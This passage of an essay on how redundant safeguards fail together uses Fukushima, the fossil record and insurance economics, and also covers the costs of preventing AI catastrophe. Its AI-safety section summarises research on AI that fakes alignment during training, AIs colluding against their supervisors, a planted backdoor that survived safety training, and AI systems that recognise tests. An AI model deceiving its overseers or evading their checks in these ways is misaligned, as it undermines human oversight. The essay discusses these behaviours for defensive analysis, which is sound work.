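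In the two-remedies model, likewise, splitting the effort gains nothing if both remedies rely on the same doubtful assumption. The gain was 8.4 percentage points when their dead ends were independent, and it would rise to 12 points if the remedies were never both dead ends. A remedy is therefore best paired with one that works when it does not, as a wind turbine may on a stormy day when a solar panel produces little power.

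### One wave at Fukushima

Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or false assumption disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a factory has two emergency generators in its basement, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If nothing else can go wrong, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that would ruin everything in the basement, the factory loses both about 1 time in 900. Adding a third generator to the basement would reduce the chance of losing all power only to about 1 in 1,000, while moving one of the original two uphill instead would reduce it to about 1 in 9,100.

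The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had this kind of weakness. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators need electricity to cool and monitor it. The plant had outside power lines, diesel generators and batteries. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how they failed on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the outside power, and the generators started within about a minute. The three reactors that had been running shut down automatically and were cooling normally. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave some 13 metres high flooded the generators, batteries, pumps and power distribution panels. Five of the six reactor units lost their main electricity supply within minutes, and three of the five soon lost battery power too. Three reactors melted down over the next three days.

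The earthquake and tsunami also hit other plants on the same coast. The National Research Council compares the heights of the wave and the equipment at each plant, measured from local sea-level reference points.

| Plant | Wave | Generators | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1 to 4 | 13 m | 2 m | A battery at Unit 3, until it ran down |
| Fukushima Daini | 9 m | 3 m | One outside power line, the batteries and one generator |
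| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | One of five outside power lines |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 m | 8 m | The generators, except one whose cooling pump flooded |

Fukushima Daini had nearly the same weakness as Daiichi, since the water disabled most of its generators. It avoided a meltdown largely because one power line had survived the earthquake. At Tokai Daini, the connection between safeguards was less obvious. The main part of the site stayed dry, but the plant lost a generator because the pump that supplied seawater to cool it was lower down and flooded.

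At Daiichi, one generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood above the flood and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Workers ran a cable from it to Unit 5, and both reactors shut down safely. The plant had stored the cable nearby, but nobody connected it until after the wave. Complete separation would therefore have been worse for Unit 5. The ideal link lets each side work alone until one needs help from the other.

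The safeguards also shared assumptions. The plant's emergency manual had no procedure for losing all power and was written on the assumption that operators could still read their instruments. Staff ended up powering instruments with vehicle batteries. IndustryWeek's *Too Safe to Fail* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found the operators had assumed a plant would never lose all its electricity for more than a short time, and had not considered trouble at several reactors at once. Regulators and the government had not challenged these assumptions, so official oversight failed for the same reason as the plant's planning. When several reactors did get into trouble, the same emergency staff had to handle them all, and an explosion at Unit 3 stopped work at Unit 2.

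The company that ran the plant had some warning. In 2008 its trial calculations for one possible earthquake gave flood heights of 13.7 to 15.7 metres, while its standard method gave a wave of 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The company could reasonably have been unsure which estimate to believe, but protecting its backup power better would have been sensible either way, because the generators stood below all the estimated water levels and depended on other barriers to keep them dry. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, argued that a few changes, including moving the emergency generators and batteries to higher ground or into watertight bunkers, could have prevented a major accident.

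According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA still supports defence in depth, but wants every layer to have enough "independence, redundancy, diversity and protection". Redundancy means spare copies, and diversity means different kinds. Daiichi had plenty of redundancy, but the generator that saved two reactors was the one of a different kind, in a different place.

### Seven techniques for making AI safe

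Google DeepMind and OpenAI also describe parts of their safety work as defence in depth, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). Dung and Mai ask whether different alignment techniques, meaning methods for stopping AI systems from causing harm, would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always coincide. These figures match those for the ten worlds, so one percentage point of shared risk would again leave the ten techniques no safer than a single technique that failed one time in a hundred.

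Dung and Mai judge seven techniques against seven conditions. One condition is that developers are unwilling to pay for safety, either in money or by accepting a less capable AI. The other six concern the AI and its training:

- Its abilities grow very suddenly or far beyond human ones.
- It learns early in training to pretend that it shares its trainers' goals.
- Several AIs work together against the people supervising them.
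- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging its work is about as hard as doing the work.
- Its good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table counts how many of these six conditions could defeat each technique, in Dung and Mai's judgement.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Extra cost |
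|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the AI's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 | Low |
| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 | Low |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | 6 | Low |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | Unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the AI that go with traits such as honesty | 2 | Low |
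| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 0, with 2 unclear | High |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 1 or 3 | High |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train their models. They also have nearly the same weaknesses. All five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so a company that used all three would still be exposed to those five. Adding representation engineering would reduce the number to two, early deception and good behaviour that doesn't carry over. Combining representation engineering with debate instead would leave only the second. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on that combination, though nobody yet knows whether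 debate works in practice.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these weaknesses because they depart from the usual training method. That departure also makes them expensive, so a company racing its rivals may refuse to use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects would be better placed to do so. If competition stops companies from paying for safety, it could remove every expensive safeguard at once, which is another form of the problem seen at Fukushima.

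These are the authors' judgements, not experimental results, and the paper contradicts itself on some of them. Its table lists iterated amplification as vulnerable to neither early deception nor collusion between AIs. But the text says the technique may be prone to both, and a later passage names only debate and Scientist AI as free of the deception problem. If the text is right, three of the six conditions could defeat iterated amplification, more than could defeat representation engineering. That would undermine the paper's claim that iterated amplification is among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses. The table also marks it as unclear whether Scientist AI would stay safe as it became more capable, while the text counts this as a weakness. Neither inconsistency affects the finding about the three cheap techniques.

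Techniques that share a weakness also need not fail together every time. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure. Suppose an AI that can fake good behaviour would get past each of two techniques half the time. If the techniques failed independently, using both would still cut the AI's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent. The paper's table identifies possible shared failures but not how often they would happen.

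Some experimental evidence suggests that standard techniques share weaknesses. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden fault that made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, further training on good answers and practice against deliberately difficult inputs could all fail to remove the fault, even in combination. The study covers one kind of fault, planted by the researchers themselves, so it is only a first step toward measuring how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and ask for experiments of this kind.

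### Living in many places

The fossil record offers a much longer test of whether spreading out protects living things. In *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, Payne and Finnegan (2007) studied about 500 million years of seabed invertebrates. They found that for most of that time, widespread genera (groups of closely related species) were more likely to survive, even after allowing for how many species each genus contained and how common it was. During mass extinctions, however, a wide range helped much less.

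They attribute this to global changes that struck animals with similar bodies and ways of life everywhere at once. In ordinary times, a genus might disappear from one coast because of a local change in the water and survive on another. If the whole ocean becomes too warm or loses too much oxygen, living on many coasts gives less protection to animals that all need the same conditions. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* similarly reports that widespread genera with many species survived best through most of the record, but that this pattern did not hold during mass extinctions.

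Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023) repeated the test on 6,562 genera in five classes of seabed animals in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*. In ordinary times, a wide range strongly protected all five classes. During mass extinctions, it had a weaker effect on bivalves (such as clams) and gastropods (such as snails), and no statistically significant effect on trilobites or either class of brachiopods (clam-like shelled animals). The results for mass extinctions are much less certain because they come from only five events, compared with 81 ordinary intervals.

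Jablonski (2008), in *Extinction and the spatial dynamics of biodiversity*, concludes that many advantages stopped helping species survive during mass extinctions, but that groups of related species with a wide combined range still survived better. The evidence therefore supports having backups in many places, but not assuming they will work as well in a global catastrophe as in local ones.

Differences in the animals' bodies seem to have mattered more during mass extinctions. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, report that the extinction 252 million years ago, at a time of rapid warming, was worst for animals with heavy shells and simple systems for breathing and circulation. But when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, animals thought to be more sensitive to acid in the ocean survived better than others. The kind of trait that protected animals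 in one disaster was a disadvantage in another, so a planner who doesn't know which disaster is coming needs backups that differ in several ways.

By this reasoning, ten island refuges that all import the same fuel and grow the same crop could fail together, like a widespread genus whose members all need the same water. Technological dangers may also be worse than the fossil evidence suggests, because someone spreading an engineered disease might search for survivors, which an asteroid doesn't do. A hostile AI might also search for them, so it is disputed whether people on other planets would be beyond its reach.

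### Choosing and testing a new safeguard

Suppose a society has a safeguard that fails one time in ten, and it can add only one more. The first candidate is just as reliable, but nine in ten of its failures happen when the existing safeguard also fails, so the chance of total failure is 9 per cent. The second candidate fails half the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, so the chance of total failure is 5 per cent. The second candidate is the better addition despite being less reliable, and would remain so unless it failed more than about 90 per cent of the time.

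The value of a new safeguard therefore depends on how often it would fail when the existing one had already failed. The near-duplicate would fail in 90 per cent of those cases, and the independent one in 50 per cent. Dung and Mai similarly say that AI researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They also see value in keeping different techniques in reserve, in case a problem that is rare today becomes common.

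This applies only when a society adds a safeguard to one it already has. A society that could afford only one should choose the most reliable. A society that adds a second should also avoid weakening the first. If paying for the independent candidate raised the existing safeguard's failure rate from 10 to 20 per cent, both would fail together 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than the existing safeguard alone before the addition.

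To use the rule, people need to estimate how independent their safeguards are before a disaster. If they can test the safeguards repeatedly, they can count how often they fail together. Suppose that two methods of detecting dangerous behaviour in an AI each miss one planted fault in ten. In 1,000 trials, both should miss the same fault about 10 times if they are independent and about 90 times if they share nine-tenths of their risk, a difference that is easy to detect. Independence is harder to test when safeguards are very reliable. If each fails only one time in 1,000 and they share nine-tenths of their risk, 10,000 trials would produce about nine joint failures, which would probably be enough to reveal the overlap. Confirming that they were fully independent would take millions of trials.

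Results from ordinary conditions can also make safeguards look more independent than they are. Fukushima's generators all started when they were needed after the earthquake, less than an hour before the tsunami hit. A palaeontologist who studied only the periods between mass extinctions would greatly overestimate how much a wide geographic range protects animals during one. An AI system that can recognise tests might also behave well in every trial, so all the safeguards would appear to work until the system was in use.

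Planners can't run repeated trials of a refuge or a settlement on Mars, but they can list what each backup needs to work, including fuel, spare parts, skilled people and money, and look for anything that appears on more than one list. They can also suppose that the first safeguard has failed, write down the likely reasons, and check whether the second would survive each one. At Fukushima, comparing equipment heights with the 2008 flood estimates would have been enough to expose the problem. These checks find only the causes that somebody thinks of, so people who don't share the designers' assumptions should do at least some of the checking.

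## What the comparison with insurance supports

Insurance companies also depend on losses not happening all at once. Suppose 10,000 households each own a $300,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. A company that charges each household $300 a year collects $3 million, enough to rebuild the ten houses that burn in an average year. If the fires are independent, more than 20 houses will burn in only about one year in 600, so a company with another $3 million in reserve can nearly always pay. Suppose instead that houses burn only when a wildfire destroys all 10,000, which happens one year in 1,000. Each household faces the same risk, but the company will eventually owe $3 billion and be unable to pay.

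An insurer whose customers all live in one town could still cover them by buying insurance of its own from firms whose other customers live elsewhere. Humanity has no such firms. After a global catastrophe, all the survivors would need help at once, and after extinction there would be nobody to pay or collect. The comparison therefore applies only to what people can do to protect themselves.

### Locks, sprinklers and dikes

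In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich trace the economics of this to a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who distinguished buying insurance from self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A stronger lock is self-protection against burglary, and a sprinkler is self-insurance against fire. Good brakes are both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

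Whether a remedy against catastrophe counts as self-insurance or self-protection depends on the loss being considered. A sealed refuge is self-insurance against a pandemic, because it reduces the loss without making the pandemic less likely. The same refuge is self-protection against extinction, which it does make less likely. Nothing can be self-insurance against extinction, because extinction can't be made less severe.

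In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply the distinction to countries, which usually can't buy insurance against wars, epidemics or environmental disasters. They imagine an island that suffers the same loss whenever it floods. The islanders can build dikes to make floods rarer, or store food in dry years to eat in flood years. The table uses the paper's flood frequencies and assumes that each flood destroys 66 tonnes of food. The last column shows how much the islanders must store each dry year to eat equally well every year.

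| Height of dikes | Frequency of floods | Food stored each dry year |
|---|---|---|
| No dikes | Every 2 years | 33 tonnes |
| 6 feet | Every 6 years | 11 tonnes |
| 15 feet | Every 11 years | 6 tonnes |

Dikes prevent floods, and they also make it cheaper to prepare for the floods that still happen. The same is true of a country that works to prevent nuclear war and stores food in case prevention fails.

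The table assumes that a tonne put into storage is a tonne available later. Ihori and McGuire think large reserves are less efficient, because preserving and delivering the food may become increasingly expensive as a country stores more. In their extreme example, storing one unit provides one unit in an emergency, but storing eight provides only four. A household should insure its whole loss if the price is fair, meaning equal to the average payout, but a country with diminishing returns to storage may do better to leave part of its loss uncovered.

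### Why caution doesn't always favour prevention

According to Courbage and colleagues, Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse society would spend more on self-insurance but not always on self-protection. Self-protection makes the worst outcome less likely but also slightly worse. Someone who pays for a lock and is burgled anyway has lost both her valuables and the price of the lock. A very cautious person may care most about how bad the worst outcome is, and so may not spend more on self-protection.

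Suppose a woman has $100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $90,000 of it. For $4,000, she can halve either the chance of the loss or its size. Both options leave her with the same amount on average. The table shows the guaranteed sum she would consider as good as each gamble, based on η, the measure of risk aversion in Martin and Pindyck's model.

| Attitude to risk | No measure | Half the chance of loss | Half the size of loss |
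|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (η = 0) | $91,000 | $91,500 | $91,500 |
| Cautious (η = 2) | $52,600 | $54,900 | $88,200 |
| Very cautious (η = 3) | $30,300 | $25,900 | $85,700 |

The very cautious woman would refuse the measure that halves the chance of loss, though a risk-neutral person would buy it. If the loss happened anyway, buying the measure would leave her with $6,000 instead of $10,000. She values the other measure highly because it guarantees her at least $51,000.

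More cautious people do spend more on self-protection when the loss is unlikely enough. Huber (2022), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, finds that this also holds when people pay now for protection against a later loss. How unlikely the loss has to be depends on the person's preferences, and a 10 per cent chance is too high for the very cautious woman.

The result for self-insurance also has an exception, because according to Courbage and colleagues, greater caution need not increase spending on self-insurance that might not work. If stored food rots, people are worse off than if they had never paid for it. Nobody can fully test a refuge before a disaster, so a cautious society has less reason to favour refuges than it would if they were certain to work.

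### When only survival matters

All of this assumes that someone survives the loss and can miss the money. Nobody survives extinction, so the reason a very cautious person might refuse to buy a lock doesn't apply.

Let V be the value someone places on humanity's survival and E the value she places on its extinction, on a scale that already reflects her attitude to risk. A plan that gives humanity a chance P of surviving has an expected utility of

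PV + (1 − P)E = E + P(V − E).

If she prefers survival, V − E is positive, and a plan with a higher P is always better. A cautious person and a gambler may choose different numbers for V and E, but they will rank the plans in the same order.

Risk aversion matters again if there is a third possible outcome. Suppose one plan spends everything on prevention and gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of flourishing and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Another spends part of the money on refuges and gives an 80 per cent chance of flourishing, a 15 per cent chance that a remnant survives in permanent poverty, and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If flourishing is worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent poverty x, the plans are worth 0.9 and 0.8 + 0.15x. The refuge plan is better if x is greater than two-thirds. Someone should therefore choose the refuge plan if she would rather accept permanent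 poverty for humanity than a gamble with a two-thirds chance of flourishing and a one-third chance of extinction.

A cautious person is more likely to feel that way, so here caution does favour a backup. But permanent poverty on that scale is also an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. A planner who wanted only to minimise the chance of existential catastrophe would choose the prevention plan, because that chance is 10 per cent under it and 20 per cent under the refuge plan.

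### Losses that money can't replace

People insure some of their most precious things for very little or not at all, and *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) explains why this can be rational. Insurance moves money from the situation where you still have something to the one where you have lost it. That is worth doing only if a dollar would help you more after the loss. If a fire destroys your car, you need money to buy another, but if it destroys your family photographs, an extra dollar may be no more useful than before, even if you are heartbroken.

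Cook and Graham show that a risk-averse owner will fully insure a replaceable possession at a fair price, but will usually buy less than full cover for an irreplaceable one. They expect a household to insure each member's life for that member's income plus the cost of a funeral. By that reasoning, parents would buy no insurance on a young child's life, though they might give everything they own to save the child.

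So we can't infer how much people want to prevent the end of the world from the fact that nobody insures against it. The same reasoning helps to divide a budget between prevention and reserves. A society should store some grain, because a tonne would be worth far more than usual after the world's harvests had failed. But reserves would be useless after extinction, so all the money spent on a danger that would leave no survivors should go to making that danger less likely.

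Cook and Graham define two ways to measure what an irreplaceable thing is worth. Its ransom is the most the owner would pay to keep it, and its compensation is the least she would accept for losing it. The ransom can't exceed her wealth, but there may be no amount of money large enough to compensate her. If people can move money at fair prices between the situation where they keep the thing and the one where they lose it, the value a government should use to decide how much to spend on protection lies between the ransom and the compensation.

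In an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, a town without fire insurance has one fire each year that does $10,000 of damage. Renting a fire engine would prevent the fire but cost $12,000. The town may still be wise to rent it, because the whole loss would otherwise fall on one unlucky family. If the town could share the loss among everyone, renting the engine would make no sense. Humanity can't share its losses with anyone else, so it may reasonably spend more than the average loss to prevent a catastrophe that would leave survivors much poorer.

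### How much to pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate a premium using the methods American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 per cent estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17 per cent risk over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would then be about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

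They propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the full set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They value the measures by how much Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. For example, if each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

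| Assumption or result | Cautious case | Case they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Value to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |
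| Smallest cut in risk that would justify $400 billion | 0.062 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |

Even in the cautious case the measures are worth their cost, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to people already alive, so people can support them without caring about distant generations. The weakest assumption is how much the measures reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible for the whole set, but it is a judgement, and in the cautious case the measures would not be worth their cost if the true figure were one in two thousand.

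Their argument for the pandemic measures has firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1 to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost. A government could accept this argument without believing any forecast about extinction.

Jones (2025) reaches a much larger figure for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* According to Gilson (2026), Jones, an economist at Stanford, is mainly concerned that someone might use AI to create a virus that kills everyone, or that a superintelligent AI might wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice. American officials value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per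 head. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones thinks spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, reports that the best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of GDP in one of Jones's cases and 5.9 per cent if safety measures are less effective. The figure rises to 29.5 per cent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

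Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. This comparison supports a smaller premium than his main calculation. At the same rate, a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or less than 0.7 per cent a year for two decades. The two results are compatible, because people often pay less for something than the most they would be willing to pay. But the lower figure suggests that voters who accepted the costs of the pandemic might not accept 5 per cent a year.

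*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that an ideal planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the very low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The paper represents those estimates with probabilities of 1 per cent.

American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost around 0.13 per cent of it, and Jones's 5 per cent would be $1.5 trillion. The gap is so large mainly because Shulman and Thornley price a list of things a government could buy now, while Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)* calculate how much safety would be worth if money could buy it. A parent might pay $100,000 for a drug that saved her child, but that doesn't justify spending $100,000 on drugs that don't work.

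Figures for the value of a life are also unreliable for large risks, because economists base them on what people pay to avoid very small ones. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 10 per cent risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which most people don't have. Cook and Graham's definition of ransom implies that nobody can pay more than their whole wealth, however much they want to live.

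Refuges do badly in this kind of calculation. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods", meaning that they improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today, few of whom would have a place inside. They suggest that governments should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to contribute for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

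They are optimistic that people can be persuaded. In one survey, only 23 per cent of people thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone, but this rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But answering a survey question is much easier than paying a tax, so this is weak evidence that voters would fund refuges.

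### Whether a backup makes people careless

Moral hazard means taking less care to avoid a loss because one is insured against it. If people believed that a refuge or a city on Mars would ensure humanity's survival, they might work less hard to prevent a catastrophe on Earth.

How much this matters depends on how good the backup is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone without a backup, and that the backup would save a remnant one time in ten. The backup would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent. If people then became careless and the chance of catastrophe rose to just over 11 per cent, the benefit would disappear. If the backup would work half the time, the chance of catastrophe would have to double to cancel the benefit. But any rise in the chance of catastrophe would leave everyone outside the backup worse off.

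The temptation to take risks is greatest if decision-makers have places in the refuge and most other people don't. A president with a bunker, for example, has a little less to lose from a nuclear war than voters do. A refuge whose residents have no say in policy wouldn't create that problem, though politicians might still use its existence as an excuse.

Ihori and McGuire describe a form of moral hazard that doesn't require anyone to be selfish. Suppose one office on their island manages the dikes and another manages the food stores. The food office stores enough for people to eat equally well in wet and dry years. The dike office then sees no benefit in preventing floods and builds nothing, because it doesn't notice that with fewer floods the islanders would give up less food for storage. They give up 33 tonnes a year, and 6-foot dikes would have reduced this to 11. They are therefore worse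 off if the dikes would have required less than 22 tonnes of food a year.

Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" and conclude that governments tend to do too much to soften disasters and too little to prevent them. Their model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real governments do this. But it suggests a cheap solution, which is to make one body responsible for both prevention and backups, or at least to make each office count the savings it creates for the other.

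Courbage and colleagues note that Ehrlich and Becker surprised many economists by finding that access to insurance sometimes leads people to spend more on self-protection. On the island, a government that pays for the stores and knows their cost has an extra reason to build dikes. A country that had to keep a large refuge running might likewise become more aware of the dangers the refuge is meant for.

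In *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, Gottlieb (2022) worries that each generation will leave the cost of protecting humanity to the next, which he calls "buck-passing." A homeowner who buys fire insurance can collect if her house burns down, but the people who paid for a self-sufficient city on Mars would be dead long before anyone needed it. Future generations can't pay their share in advance or punish their ancestors for failing to act. The next generation would face the same temptation, so the city might never be built.

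People also tend to value future lives less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit in 100 years is worth 0.76 per cent of the same benefit today. Gottlieb cites a telephone survey in which people treated saving one life now as equal to saving 45 in 100 years, and another study in which the ratio was as high as 243. But the ratio depends a great deal on how the question is asked. It fell to about 3 when a researcher asked people to fill in the number of future lives themselves instead of choosing between two programmes.

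One response is to win support for a long project by promoting its short-term benefits. Gottlieb doubts that this would work for space colonies, because the profitable activities don't require a colony. A company could mine helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors, with a small outpost on the Moon, and would have no reason to expand it into a city. Public enthusiasm may not last either. NASA received 4.4 per cent of federal spending in 1966 but 0.5 per cent in 2018.

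Countries can pass costs to each other as well as to their descendants. The United States has about 4.5 per cent of the world's people, so if it paid to protect humanity by itself, it would receive only a small part of the benefit. In Ihori and McGuire's model of two allied countries, one may end up paying for both prevention and reserves while the other pays for nothing. The country that pays is then no better off than it would be alone. If one country specialises in prevention and the other in reserves, both gain. Countries with different strengths might therefore divide the work of protecting humanity, provided each could trust the others to do their part.

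Because of these problems, people will probably do too little of everything, whether or not backups also make them careless. The problems are worst for slow projects such as a Mars colony. Most of Shulman and Thornley's measures would protect the people paying for them, so a government can defend those measures to voters as ordinary self-interest.

### Making AI developers pay

Some people use "insurance" for a different proposal, in which companies that create a danger pay everyone they put at risk. AI safety researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) argued in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* that AI companies should have to buy "apocalypse insurance" at a price that would make reckless behaviour unaffordable.

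Ordinary liability insurance wouldn't work. If a company's AI killed everyone, the insurer would never have to pay, so it could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants companies to pay people in advance for the risk. He compares this to charging a factory for the lead dust it spreads over its neighbours. The payment is more like a tax, or buying consent, than insurance, and is mainly meant to change what companies do.

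If each life is valued at $10 million, a company that imposed a 1 per cent risk of death on every American would owe them about $33 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. No company could pay that out of its current income, so it would have to make its AI safer or stop.

The proposal faces practical problems. Regulators would have to decide how large the risk was, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Some people wouldn't accept the risk for any amount of money. A company might offer people a share of the enormous wealth it expected to create while still exposing them to the same danger. Soares presents the idea as a principle, not a detailed policy, and doubts that the world could organise such a scheme.

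The benefits of AI could in principle be large enough to compensate people for a small risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates the largest acceptable risk in a scenario where AI raises economic growth to 30 per cent a year but carries a one-off risk of causing extinction when it takes over. An ideal planner with moderate risk aversion and a 3 per cent discount rate would accept this only if the risk was below 0.28 per cent. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about 36 times as high.

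A market for ordinary AI insurance already exists. Trout (2026), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that AI is causing growing losses for major insurers. Some have begun to exclude it from their policies, which leaves room for specialist firms and start-ups. These firms could charge careful developers less, as car insurers do with careful drivers. But they will charge only for losses they might have to pay, so their prices can't reflect the risk of extinction.

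### Which conclusions follow

The comparison with insurance is a good answer to anyone who thinks it foolish to pay for protection against something that will probably never happen. If a house doesn't burn down, its owner hasn't wasted her premiums. Likewise, a century without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the money spent on preventing one was wasted.

But a sensible homeowner also asks what a policy costs and what it covers. Calling a Mars colony "insurance" doesn't make it better value than monitoring wastewater. The size of the loss doesn't justify paying any price either, because the same argument would apply to every danger that might cause extinction, and no society can spend its whole income on each of them.

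The comparison also gives little support to diversification. A homeowner doesn't usually buy several fire policies for one house, and doing so wouldn't make a fire less likely. The insurer is the one who diversifies, by covering many houses that are unlikely to burn at the same time. The case for spending on several remedies has to rest mainly on the chance that they would fail for different reasons.
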